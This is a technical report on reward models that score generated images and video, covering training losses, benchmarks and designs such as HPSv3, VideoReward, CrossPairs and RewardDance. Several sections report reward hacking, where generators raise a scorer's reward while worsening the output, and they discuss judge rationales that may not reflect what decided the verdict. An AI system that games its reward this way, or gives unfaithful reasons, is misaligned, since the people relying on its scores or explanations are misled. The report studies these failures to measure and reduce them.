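# Reward models for image and video generation: scalar scores, written judgements and what they explain

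## What reward models for images and video do, and two ways to build them

A reward model scores or compares generated outputs to approximate human preference. For image and video generation, it takes a text prompt and an image or video, and returns either a number or a choice between two candidates. Developers use the result to train a generator or to choose among its outputs. Recent reward models usually start from a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images or video frames as input. Some developers have the model output only a number, with no text. Others have it write something, from a single "yes" to a long chain of reasoning, and read the score from that text. The text can make the score more accurate without explaining it, and the reverse is also possible.

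### Why a generator needs a learned judge

A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it cannot check in the same way whether a picture shows "a red cube to the left of two blue balls", or whether the picture is any good. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) names this as a difference between images and fields such as mathematics or coding. Older automatic metrics measure only part of image quality and fit to the prompt. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images is, statistically, from a set of real ones, so it cannot score a single image. CLIPScore compares numerical summaries of an image and its prompt, and it often misses errors of composition. *GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024) introduces a public voting site for generators and argues that such metrics correlate too weakly with human preference to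 be trusted.

The remaining option is to have people judge, which is slow and expensive. Hu and colleagues paid professional annotators $85 an hour and had three of them look at every pair. A reward model costs far less per picture, and developers use it in three ways.

One is selection, in which the generator makes $n$ candidates for a prompt $c$ and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, $x^* = \arg\max_i r(x_i, c)$. Hu and colleagues tried this with eight candidates per prompt and GPT-5 as the judge. The image generator FLUX's score on a generation test rose from 73% to 79%, with no change to the generator.

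Reinforcement learning uses the same score as a training signal. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write the objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,c)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the generator in training and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a copy of it from before training. The second term is a penalty that grows as the two drift apart, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty is there partly because of reward hacking: a generator can raise its reward score without improving, or while worsening, what people see.

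A reward model can also label data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, trained a video reward model called VideoReward and used it to relabel their own training pairs. They took an equal-weight average of its scores for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, and marked the higher-scoring video in each pair as preferred. They then trained a generator on those pairs with direct preference optimisation, which learns from preferred and rejected examples without running the reward model during training. Any systematic error in the reward model's scores carries over into a dataset labelled this way.

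### Turning preferences into scores

Most preference data consists of pairs: one prompt, two outputs, and a record of which one people preferred. The Bradley-Terry model connects such records to scores. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that people prefer A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and the training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the output people actually preferred.

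Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69 that people prefer A. If they preferred A, the loss is 0.37. If they preferred B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is 1.17, so training changes the two scores more.

If we add 5 to both scores, they become 6.2 and 5.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. A score of 1.2 therefore has no absolute meaning. Because both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, the added constant could also differ from one prompt to the next without changing the loss. This kind of training therefore doesn't guarantee that a 1.2 on one prompt is better than a 0.9 on another. That hardly matters when choosing among eight pictures made from the same prompt, but it matters more when filtering a whole dataset with a single cut-off.

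An alternative is to have annotators rate each output from 1 to 5 and train the model to reproduce the ratings. Ratings have a fixed scale, but they are coarse. Liu and colleagues report that annotators could still tell apart two videos they had given the same rating.

The Bradley-Terry formula has no place for a tie. Jiang and colleagues, who needed it to rank generators, got round this by duplicating every vote and counting half of the ties as wins for each side. Liu and colleagues instead trained VideoReward with an extended version that includes ties:

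$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}}$$

The probability for B is the same expression with the letters exchanged, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. When $\theta = 1$, the probability of a tie is zero and the formula is the ordinary one. A larger $\theta$ makes ties more likely. Liu and colleagues set it to 5, so scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give a 31% chance that people prefer A, 8% that they prefer B and 61% that they call it a tie. A tie remains the most likely outcome until the scores are about 1.5 apart, so training encourages the model to give evenly matched videos similar scores and to keep large gaps for clear wins.

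### Discriminative and generative designs

A discriminative reward model computes its score directly from internal features and writes no text. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction in which a pre-trained VLM processes the prompt and the output, and its last internal representation is converted into a single number. Usually an added layer, called the scoring head, does this conversion. The whole model is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

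A generative reward model gives its judgement by predicting tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model handles. In the comparative form that Wang and colleagues describe, the model receives a plain-language instruction, the prompt and two candidates, and predicts "A" or "B" as its answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that matches the human choice. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.69 and people preferred A, the loss is again 0.37, as in the discriminative case. However, the probability now comes from the model's ordinary next-word prediction instead of the gap between two scores.

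A generative reward model doesn't have to write reasons. Su and colleagues ask a model "Is this a good image of:" followed by the prompt, and use the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. They place this method between the two designs because it yields a continuous number, but this report counts it as generative because the score comes from a predicted token. Other generative reward models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the final answer. Their output has a thinking part, which analyses the candidates, and an answer part, which gives the final score or preference.

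The other distinction is between pointwise models, which score one output alone, and pairwise models, which pick the better of two. Take the prompt about the red cube and the two blue balls. Image A gets everything right but looks flat and dull. Image B has lovely light and three balls. With invented values, the judgements might come out like this:

| Design | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, pointwise | The prompt and one image at a time | 1.2 for A, 0.4 for B |
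| Generative, pointwise | A yes-or-no question about one image at a time | Probability of "yes": 0.81 for A, 0.58 for B |
| Generative, pairwise | The prompt and both images | "A" |
| Generative, pairwise, with chain of thought | The prompt and both images | "The cube is red and on the left in both. Image B has three balls, not two. Answer: A" |

A reward model's judgements can take a different form from its training data. The discriminative model in the top row learned from pairs of images, but it scores each image separately.

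A pointwise model scores each candidate once, and those scores can rank any number of candidates. A pairwise model needs seven comparisons to pick a winner from eight images by knockout, or 28 to compare every image with every other, and the full set of results may be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Pairwise models also tend to favour whichever candidate comes first (or second), which is called position bias. Hu and colleagues deal with it by running each pair in both orders and counting both answers, so a judge that always picks the first candidate gets exactly half of them right. However, a pairwise model takes both images as input and can compare details directly. Chain of thought takes more compute, since the model has to generate its reasoning token by token for every judgement, whereas a scoring head needs a single pass.

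### Three senses of "interpretable"

Developers of reward models have several things in mind when they call a score interpretable, and the properties come apart.

Sometimes they mean that the score splits into named parts, called dimensions. VideoReward, for example, gives separate numbers for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. In the case above, image A would score well on alignment and badly on looks, and a developer who cares more about alignment could give it more weight. The model doesn't need to write any text to do this, but a low number for motion quality does not show which movement went wrong.

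A rationale is the text a reward model gives as its reasons for a score or preference, and it can give more information than the score or preference alone. For example, it might include the sentence "Image B has three balls, not two". Anyone with the picture can check that sentence, and a developer might use it to fix the prompt or the generator. It would be useful even if it had not affected the model's score or preference.

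The stated reason may well have played no part in the verdict. The model might have picked A because A came first, then written a sentence about the balls because such sentences usually appear in comparisons, and the rationale would read exactly the same. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reflects what determined the verdict. Testing it requires changing something, by painting out the third ball, swapping the order of the images, or altering the written reasons, and checking whether the verdict changes. A faithful rationale can still be false, as when a model miscounts the balls in image B and prefers B for having the right number.

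The way such models are trained gives some reason to doubt their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues train theirs by reinforcement learning with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which rewards each sampled answer relative to others for the same input. In the basic scheme, an output earns one point for using the required format and one if its final preference matches the human label. Neither point depends on whether the reasoning is true or whether the preference follows from it. The scheme may well still encourage useful reasoning, because reasoning that leads to better verdicts should earn more reward on average. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, collect related findings on text-only models, including chains of thought full of inconsistencies and factual errors, and models that fail to act on knowledge they demonstrably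 have. Those models were solving problems rather than judging images, so the findings are a reason to test reward models for similar faults but do not show that they have them.

### What the benchmarks count

Researchers usually measure a reward model by its preference accuracy, the share of human-labelled pairs in which the model picks the output people preferred. This tests only which output the model picks, not why. It doesn't even show that the choice was based on relevant features because, as Su and colleagues point out, the two images in a pair often differ in style, artefacts and content all at once. A model can therefore get many pairs right based on appearance alone.

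GenAI-Bench comes from a voting site run by Jiang and colleagues. Visitors enter a prompt, see outputs from two anonymous generators, and vote for the left one, the right one, a tie, or "both are bad". After a safety filter, Jiang and colleagues released about 1,700 votes on images, 900 on image editing and 1,100 on video. Liu and colleagues count 1,891 video pairs in the benchmark, so different papers may report results on different sets. The clips last two seconds or slightly more and come mostly from early generators. When Jiang and colleagues reviewed 303 valid votes, they found 76% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 7% wrong, so a perfect judge would not score 100%.

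Liu and colleagues built VideoGen-RewardBench for newer video. It has 26,457 pairs of four- to six-second clips, which 12 generators made from 420 prompts. Three annotators compared each pair on visual quality, motion quality, text alignment and overall quality, with ties allowed, and another reviewer settled disagreements.

Multimodal RewardBench 2, by Hu and colleagues, has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: text-to-image generation, image editing, answers that mix text and images, and reasoning about images. It contains no video. For the three generation tasks, Hu and colleagues first ran nine VLM judges over every pair in both orders and discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the judgements agreed. Then they removed pairs on which the human annotators disagreed widely, gave ratings near the middle of the scale or tied. About half the annotated pairs remained, with 95.6% agreement among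 annotators. These selection steps partly explain the two figures people quote from the benchmark, the models' modest accuracy and the humans' high agreement.

In 57% of its pairs, both outputs come from the same generator, as in best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. GenAI-Bench compares outputs from different generators. On the three generation tasks, Hu and colleagues found the best judges 5 to 13 percentage points less accurate on same-generator pairs, so accuracy on pairs from different generators probably overstates how well a reward model will do in these uses. Still, across the judges they tried, benchmark accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the quality of the output that the judge picked out of eight.

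Comparing accuracies across papers takes care because chance performance depends on how ties are handled. Jiang and colleagues had models predict one of four labels and counted exact matches, so random guessing scores about 25%. Dropping tied pairs leaves two possible answers and raises chance to 50%, the same as for Multimodal RewardBench 2.

Keeping the ties is harder, since two continuous scores are almost never exactly equal. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) treats a metric as a three-way classifier. Liu and colleagues adopt its procedure, which tries many thresholds, calls a pair a tie if its score gap is below the threshold, and keeps the threshold with the highest accuracy. Liu and colleagues report these percentages for random scores.

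| Labels | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench, video | 33.7 | 49.8 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, overall | 41.9 | 50.3 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, visual quality | 47.4 | 49.9 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, motion quality | 59.1 | 49.6 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, text alignment | 37.3 | 50.4 |

With random scores, the best threshold is either so wide that every pair counts as a tie or so narrow that none does. The wide threshold gives an accuracy equal to the share of ties, and the narrow one gives half the share of the other pairs. The narrow threshold therefore cannot give more than 50%, so the 59% for motion means that about 59% of the motion labels must be ties. Three trained reward models in the same comparison also scored between 59.03% and 59.05% on motion, presumably because their best threshold also made nearly every pair count as a tie. One of them ranked 61% of the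 decided pairs correctly, but this was not visible in the figure with ties. Deutsch and colleagues recommend reporting separate precision and recall for ties and for correct rankings, which would make such differences visible.

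## HPSv3 and VideoReward: scores without reasons

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, all from 2023, set the pattern for discriminative reward models. PickScore and HPSv2 start from CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text and learned to give an image and its caption similar numerical summaries. ImageReward starts from BLIP, another model trained on images and captions. Their developers fine-tuned them on human choices between images made from the same prompt, using about 584,000 pairs for PickScore, 798,000 for HPSv2 and 137,000 for ImageReward. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) argues that these scorers may not carry over to newer generators, because most of their training images came from Stable Diffusion and its variants, and that their encoders miss detail that people care about.

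### A larger model and a million pairs

HPSv3 uses Qwen2-VL-7B, a VLM with seven billion parameters, in place of the older encoders. The VLM processes the image and the prompt together and passes its output to a small scoring head. Ma and colleagues trained the whole model, not only the head.

The HPSv3 paper introduces HPDv3, a training dataset with 1.17 million comparisons among 1.08 million images. Most of the images come from generators, and about 58,000 high-quality photographs serve as examples of the highest quality. Between 9 and 19 people judged each newly annotated pair, and only pairs with at least 95% confidence in the label were used for training. The final training set of 1.5 million pairs also includes samples from the three older datasets and choices that Midjourney users made among their own images.

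The instructions to annotators list detail, artistry and aesthetics among the criteria, and add the tip "do not only consider the text and image correlation". In two sample records that Ma and colleagues print, annotators averaged 9.6 and 5.7 seconds per pair, which leaves little time to count the objects in both pictures and check them against a prompt.

Annotators also make mistakes, and some pairs are nearly even. HPSv3's head therefore outputs two numbers for each image, a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and the score is a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The probability that people prefer image 1 is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both distributions:

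$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \iint \sigma(r_1 - r_2)\, \mathcal{N}(r_1 \mid \mu_1, s_1)\, \mathcal{N}(r_2 \mid \mu_2, s_2)\, dr_1\, dr_2$$

Scores of exactly 1.2 and 0.4 gave a 69% chance that people prefer the first image. If those scores are instead the means of two distributions, each with a spread of 2, the chance drops to about 60%. The loss when people chose the other image drops from 1.17 to about 0.91, so a doubtful label does less damage. In practice this helped only a little, adding 2.2 percentage points on PickScore's test set and less than one point on each of the other three.

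The preference accuracies that Ma and colleagues report, in per cent, are:

| Reward model | ImageReward test set | PickScore test set | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

HPSv3 trained on pairs from all four sources, so the table doesn't show how it does on unfamiliar data. The large gain on HPDv3 needed both the new model and the new data. When Ma and colleagues trained the HPSv3 design on HPDv2 alone, it reached 66.6% on HPDv3, barely above HPSv2. When they trained CLIP on the new data, it reached 63.5%. Model size mattered too, since a two-billion-parameter version of the same VLM reached only 66.3%.

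Ma and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 by reinforcement learning, using each of the four scorers as the reward. With HPSv2, the generator tended to add accessories, objects that weren't in the prompt and decorative spots of light. It did this much less with HPSv3, though the evidence is sample images rather than a count.

### Three scores for a video

Ma and colleagues concede that one overall score gives no insight into finer qualities such as colour, style or sharpness. VideoReward, also called VideoAlign, partly addresses this for video by scoring visual quality, motion quality and text alignment separately. Visual quality covers what a still frame can show, such as sharpness, detail and plausible anatomy. Motion quality covers stability between frames, whether movement looks physically right, and whether anything moves at all. Text alignment covers how well the video matches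 the subject, actions, setting, style and camera movement in the prompt. Liu and colleagues used 12 generators to make 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts, and paired them into 182,000 comparisons. For VideoGen-RewardBench, three annotators compared each pair of videos on every dimension, with ties allowed.

VideoReward is a two-billion-parameter VLM that scores a video separately for visual quality, motion and text alignment. A VLM processes its input in order, and each token can draw only on earlier tokens. The common method takes all the scores from one last token, after both the video and the prompt, so the same video can get different visual-quality scores with different prompts. Liu and colleagues call this context leakage. To prevent it, they put one special token for visual quality and one for motion between the video and the prompt, and a token for text alignment after the prompt.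 One linear layer turns the model's representation at each of these tokens into a score. Because the visual and motion tokens come before the prompt, its wording cannot affect their scores, and this is guaranteed without a written rationale.

VideoReward ranks 73.6% of the decided pairs in VideoGen-RewardBench correctly, against 67.6% for the next best model Liu and colleagues tried. The shared annotation scheme probably helps. Training with ties made little difference to accuracy on decided pairs but a large difference when tied pairs were counted. Replacing the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with the extended one then raised accuracy on motion from 59.4%, practically the same as for random scores, to 64.6%, and on visual quality from 52.3% to 60.5%. Adding the separate tokens improved the ranking of decided pairs on motion by about two points and slightly worsened it on visual quality.

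Separate scores show a trade-off that an average can hide. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with reward guidance, which adjusts an unfinished video at each generation step to raise a weighted sum of the three scores. The user chooses the weights. The table gives the percentage of cases in which VideoReward scored the guided video above the unguided one.

| Weights (visual : motion : text) | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
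|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 0 : 1 | 60.6 | 46.5 | 70.4 |
| 0.1 : 0.1 : 0.8 | 66.5 | 63.7 | 60.9 |
| 0.5 : 0.5 : 0 | 86.4 | 93.2 | 26.7 |

By VideoReward's measure, the videos in the bottom row look and move better, but almost three in four fit the prompt worse. The same thing happened by accident in one of the training experiments, where a version of direct preference optimisation had win rates of 88% on visual quality, 91% on motion and 28% on text alignment. The mean is 69%, well above the 50% that would indicate no change, so a developer who saw only the mean would have considered the run a success.

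A developer can also leave out a score that doesn't apply. Liu and colleagues used only VideoReward's text-alignment score on GenAI-Bench, because the clips there look so different from the model's training videos. That score alone ranked 72.9% of the pairs correctly, excluding ties.

### What preference training does to visual understanding

A scorer can do well on preference accuracy without being good at working out what a picture contains. Su and colleagues, at Stanford University, tested this by reversing the usual comparison. In preference data the prompt stays the same and the images differ. Their test keeps the image $x$ fixed and compares its scores under a correct prompt $c_w$ and an incorrect one $c_l$:

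$$P(c_w \succ c_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x, c_w) - r(x, c_l)\right)$$

A photo of a black mug with red liquid should score higher for "a black mug with red liquid" than for "a red mug with black liquid". Both scores use the same image, so the scorer can't pass by favoring prettier images.

Su and colleagues made such pairs from existing tests of visual understanding. In Winoground, the two captions describe the same things arranged differently. SugarCrepe adds, replaces or swaps details. WhatsUp and part of CVBench test positions, while CountBench and another part of CVBench (CV-Count) test counting. Random guessing gives 50% on all of them. The last column of the table is for a VLM with no preference training, which Su and colleagues scored by its probability of answering "Yes".

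| Test | ImageReward | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB (human preference) | 65.1 | 65.7 | 66.8 | 56.6 |
| Winoground | 56.8 | 54.2 | 66.9 | 83.4 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped details | 83.9 | 67.0 | 72.1 | 95.7 |
| WhatsUp | 52.0 | 50.0 | 85.9 | 97.0 |
| CV-Count | 55.6 | 56.2 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| CountBench | 63.4 | 79.9 | 87.2 | 85.9 |

The older scorers are close to guessing on positions. HPSv3 does far better there, but it is worse than ImageReward at noticing swapped details, despite its much larger backbone (the pre-trained model underneath the head). Compared with the untrained VLM, HPSv3 predicts human preferences about ten points better but does worse on every visual test in the table except CountBench.

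Su and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's base model, but Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B, so part of the gap may be progress between the two generations. Su and colleagues' own training runs give a cleaner comparison. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, with a scoring head on ImageRewardDB, the dataset behind ImageReward. Its preference accuracy rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its average over the visual tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. Winoground fell from 75.9% to 66.8% and WhatsUp from 91.2% to 73.2%. A different VLM, SmolVLM2, lost almost as much on average, falling from 76.1% to 69.4%. So the loss is real, although its size for HPSv3 is uncertain.

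Another problem is that the test compares scores across prompts, and training on pairs that share a prompt does not make those scores comparable. A scorer could therefore fail some of the fixed-image comparisons without misjudging any image, which may account for some of the measured loss.

### Why gentler training did not help

Su and colleagues tried to preserve more of the VLM's visual understanding by limiting how much training could change the model. They tested two sizes of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and adds a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices. They also tried training only the last four layers of the language model instead of the last nine. All three variants kept slightly more visual understanding than their standard method but predicted preferences less well, and none came near the original VLM's visual understanding.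 Checkpoints from early in training did worse on the visual tests than later ones, so simple overfitting doesn't explain the loss.

The VLM's image encoder stayed frozen in all of these runs, so the language model still received the same visual information. Training changed how its later layers used that information. LoRA limits the size of that change but doesn't alter the training pairs, and apparently even a small change is enough to make the score depend more on appearance.

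Weight merging blends the trained model with the original:

$$\phi_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{tuned}}$$

Preference accuracy was highest at $\lambda = 1$, which means no merging, although in other settings an intermediate $\lambda$ has kept much of what both models could do. Visual understanding fell below a straight line between the two endpoints, especially at small $\lambda$. Su and colleagues point out that the theory behind merging covers the fine-tuning task, which is predicting preferences, but not other abilities. The scoring head may also contribute to the problem. The original VLM has none, so every blend has to use the trained model's head, which was trained on different features.

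### CrossPairs

Su and colleagues conclude that the problem is in the data, so they train on the same kind of pair they use for testing. A CrossPair has one image and two prompts, one that matches the image and one that doesn't. For example, the picture with a red cube and three blue balls could be paired with a prompt for three balls and another for two.

Their argument for this splits the score into two parts, $r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c)$. Here $a(x)$ is the image's average score over all prompts, so it reflects general appeal, and $m(x,c)$ is whatever depends on the prompt. For an ordinary pair, the difference between the scores is

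$$\left[a(x_w) - a(x_l)\right] + \left[m(x_w,c) - m(x_l,c)\right]$$

and training can often reduce the loss by improving $a$ alone. In a CrossPair, $a(x)$ appears in both scores and cancels, which leaves $m(x,c_w) - m(x,c_l)$. Only the part that depends on the prompt can reduce the loss. A preference for certain wordings doesn't cancel, however, so the wrong prompts have to sound as natural as the right ones.

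Su and colleagues needed no new images or annotators. They took datasets of questions about images and altered the correct captions by rule, swapping the attributes of two objects, turning "left" into "right", or changing a count by one. This gave them about 37,000 CrossPairs, which they mixed with 120,000 ordinary pairs from ImageRewardDB. They did not change the loss or the scoring head.

With this mixture, Qwen3-2B's preference accuracy was again 66.3%, and its average on the visual tests was 85.3%, practically the same as before preference training. CV-Count rose to 71.7%, well above the original 60.4%. But accuracy on CVBench's questions about positions, which had dropped from 87.3% to 78.9% with ordinary pairs, dropped further to 74.5% with CrossPairs.

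Besides making scores comparable between prompts, CrossPairs improves comparisons between images that share a prompt. On MJ-Bench, where people have marked which of two images generated for the same prompt fits it better, CrossPairs raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0%, and from 66.1% to 75.0% on counting.

The scorer also helps image generators more than other reward models do. GenEval checks whether images contain the objects, colours, positions and numbers in a prompt. When the scorer picked the best of 50 images, SD-Turbo reached 64.5%, against 62.4% with HPSv3, and FLUX.1-Schnell reached 78.1%, against 75.5%. With only four or eight candidates, the lead over the best rival was within sampling noise. Su and colleagues report that the scorer beat other reward models by an average of 4.0% in selection and 5.5% in reinforcement learning.

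The same scorer trained without CrossPairs did only slightly worse in selection, and not consistently, but much worse in reinforcement learning. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 61.5% on GenEval after 50 rounds of training against the CrossPairs scorer. Against the scorer trained without them, it fell from about 46% at round 10 to about 39% at round 50. A likely reason is that selection can only choose among images the generator already makes, while reinforcement learning changes the generator, which can drift further towards whatever the scorer overvalues. HPSv3 had a similar effect in one of the printed examples. Given a prompt for a flat vector logo on a white background, the generator trained with HPSv3 made a photorealistic portrait on a black one.

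### Is the scalar design at fault?

This evidence suggests that the scalar format is mostly not the cause of the lower average. The model with CrossPairs is also scalar and has the same backbone, head and loss as the one without. Changing about a quarter of the training pairs was enough to restore the average. Scale alone hadn't done this for HPSv3, which trained on about ten times as many pairs. The instructions to HPSv3's annotators also fit the explanation that the training data matters more, since they discourage judging by the prompt alone.

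The data may not be the only cause, though, because the way a model gives its score also affects how much visual understanding it loses. When Su and colleagues trained the probability of "Yes" on the ordinary pairs, without a scoring head, the model kept more of its visual understanding but predicted preferences about two points less well. They didn't try CrossPairs on pairwise models or on models that write their judgements. Separating the effects of data and design takes a controlled comparison on one backbone, which the work on DeScore and Z-Reward includes.

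Scalar scores have a strong practical advantage. HPSv3 doesn't have to generate text, so Ma and colleagues could use it to score 132,000 images when ranking 11 generators.

The scores are also finely graded. LiFT, a generative reward model for video, gives scores from 1 to 3, so two videos often tie. Liu and colleagues had to break those ties at random to compute LiFT's accuracy on decided pairs. Coarse scores are a bigger problem in reinforcement learning with relative rewards, as in GRPO. If eight images made from one prompt all get a 2, the scores provide no training signal. Continuous scores almost always differ, although the differences may be mostly noise when the images are nearly identical.

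Scalar models are also simple to train, because each labelled pair gives a gradient directly, whereas a model that learns to reason by reinforcement learning has to write several answers before it gets any signal. This reasoning is based on how the loss works, since none of these teams compared the stability of the two kinds of training. Su and colleagues used default settings throughout. They also recommend scalar scores for filtering data, though a single cut-off may not suit every prompt.

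A scalar score is also differentiable, so a developer can calculate which small changes to a video would raise it. Reward guidance depends on this. Liu and colleagues blame differentiability for VideoReward's remaining risk of reward hacking.

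## RewardDance: the probability of the word "yes" as the score

RewardDance, which ByteDance published in September 2025, outputs a single differentiable number like a scalar scorer, but has no scoring head. A VLM receives a question about two images, and the reward is the probability it gives to the answer "yes". Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that this format suits a VLM better than a scoring head and lets reward models keep improving as they grow to 26 billion parameters. They also claim, on much weaker evidence, that the judgements are interpretable and that the largest models resolve reward hacking.

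### How the score works

The model receives two images, the prompt and an instruction. The instruction lists what to check (objects, written text, style and surroundings) and asks whether image 2 is better than image 1. The reward is

$$r_\theta(x_1, x_2, y, i) = P_\theta(\text{"yes"} \mid x_1, x_2, y, i)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the images, $y$ is the prompt and $i$ is the instruction. In the example with the red cube, image A (correct but dull) might get 0.9 against image B, which has a ball too many. Against a better rival it would get less, so the number measures A's advantage over one particular reference image. Nothing in the formula makes the two orders agree, either. A model that gives 0.9 to "yes" could still give 0.3 when the images change places, where a consistent judge would give 0.1.

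*OneReward* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also from ByteDance, had used the same kind of reward for image editing a month earlier. The question given to its reward model specified the task and the criterion, and the reference image came from a frozen copy of the generator. RewardDance adds larger models, a way of choosing reference images, and training on written reasons.

To train a generator, Wu and colleagues first have it produce up to 16 images for a prompt. RewardDance compares every pair (120 pairs for 16 images), and the winners become the references. The generator then produces a new image, and a method called ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning) uses the gradient of the "yes" probability to adjust the generator's weights, in effect training it to beat the best of its earlier images.

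There is also a pointwise variant, which receives one image and an instruction asking whether it meets a high standard. Its training loss combines Bradley-Terry with a small cross-entropy term that labels preferred images "yes" and rejected ones "no":

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l) - \lambda\left[\ln P(\text{"yes"} \mid x_w, y, i) + \ln P(\text{"no"} \mid x_l, y, i)\right]$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the "yes" probabilities of the preferred and rejected images, and $\lambda$ is a small weight. Suppose $r_w$ is 0.81 and $r_l$ is 0.58, with the remaining probability on "no". The Bradley-Terry part contributes 0.58. The cross-entropy part, before weighting, contributes 0.21 for the preferred image and 0.87 for the rejected one, so it mainly pushes the rejected image's score down.

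The added term also ties the scores to a fixed level, which the Bradley-Terry loss alone doesn't do. But its labels are crude, because an image that won one comparison and lost another is labelled both "yes" and "no". Wu and colleagues added the term to help training converge. They use the pointwise variant where speed matters, to drop the weaker candidates while several images are still being generated.

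### Does a scoring head fit a VLM badly?

In pre-training, a VLM learns to predict the next token. A scoring head replaces the layer that makes those predictions and has to learn to output a number on an arbitrary scale. Wu and colleagues call this a mismatch and argue that it keeps the model from using all its pre-trained knowledge. The model can answer a yes-or-no question by predicting the next token, as it did in pre-training.

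The two designs are closer than this suggests. A language model's output layer gives each token a score, which is a weighted sum of the last internal representation, the same one that a scoring head uses. If "yes" and "no" are the only likely answers, then

$$P(\text{"yes"}) = \sigma(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}) = \sigma\left((w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot h\right)$$

where $h$ is the representation, $w$ stands for the output weights of each token and $z$ for the resulting scores. This is a linear scoring head followed by a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Its weights come from pre-training, whereas those of a new head start out random. The mismatch is therefore mostly about where training starts, and a large dataset could well make up for a poor start.

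Su and colleagues found that training the "Yes" probability preserved more visual understanding than training a scoring head, but preference accuracy was about two points lower. Both versions used Qwen3-2B, the same preference pairs and the same nine trainable layers. The "Yes" version kept nearly all of the original model's visual understanding early in training and lost only a little afterwards. The format therefore seems to protect the kind of pre-trained knowledge that HPSv3 lost in preference training.

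Some of the shortfall in preference accuracy may come from the loss function. Su and colleagues put the two "Yes" probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula, where they can differ by at most 1. The predicted chance that people prefer the better image therefore never exceeds $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, however large the difference in quality. A scoring head has no such limit, and using $z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$ in place of the probability would remove it. The experiment also had no cross-entropy term and no reference image, so it is stronger evidence against the pointwise variant than against the pairwise design.

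Wu and colleagues used reward models with eight billion parameters in their own comparison. Human evaluators scored the trained generators' images out of 100 on whether they contained the key elements of 240 prompts. Seedream 3.0 is ByteDance's image generator.

| Reward model | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring head, one image | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| "Yes", one image | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| "Yes", with a reference image | 73.0 | 81.6 |

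Replacing the head gained 0.8 and 0.3 points, and adding a reference image gained another 1.4 and 0.6. These figures have no error margins, and a gain of 0.3 points on 240 prompts could easily be chance.

An outside comparison found an even smaller difference between the two formats. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), from Tencent and several universities, trained video reward models to judge physical plausibility and deformed subjects. On videos from unfamiliar generators, a linear head reached 78.7% and the "yes" output 78.5%. On text alignment, both formats produced only a few distinct scores, and the resulting ties lowered both results to about 32%. Lian and colleagues were proposing their own more elaborate head, which reached 80.1% on the unfamiliar generators and 60.3% on text alignment. They may have tuned the other two designs less carefully, but they had no obvious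 reason to favour one of those two over the other.

They also tried adding a cross-entropy term to their own design. Accuracy hardly changed (78.3% with it, 78.5% without), but a video generator trained on the result scored only 0.12 for motion quality, against 0.33 without it. They attribute the drop to cross-entropy pushing scores towards two values and hiding small differences in quality. The average score gap between good and bad videos did shrink by a fifth, but that can't fully explain the drop, because they trained the generator with GRPO, which divides by the spread of scores in each group and so cancels any uniform shrinkage. The result suggests a possible problem with RewardDance's mixed loss but doesn't test it, since the term was attached to a different head.

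### From 1 to 26 billion parameters

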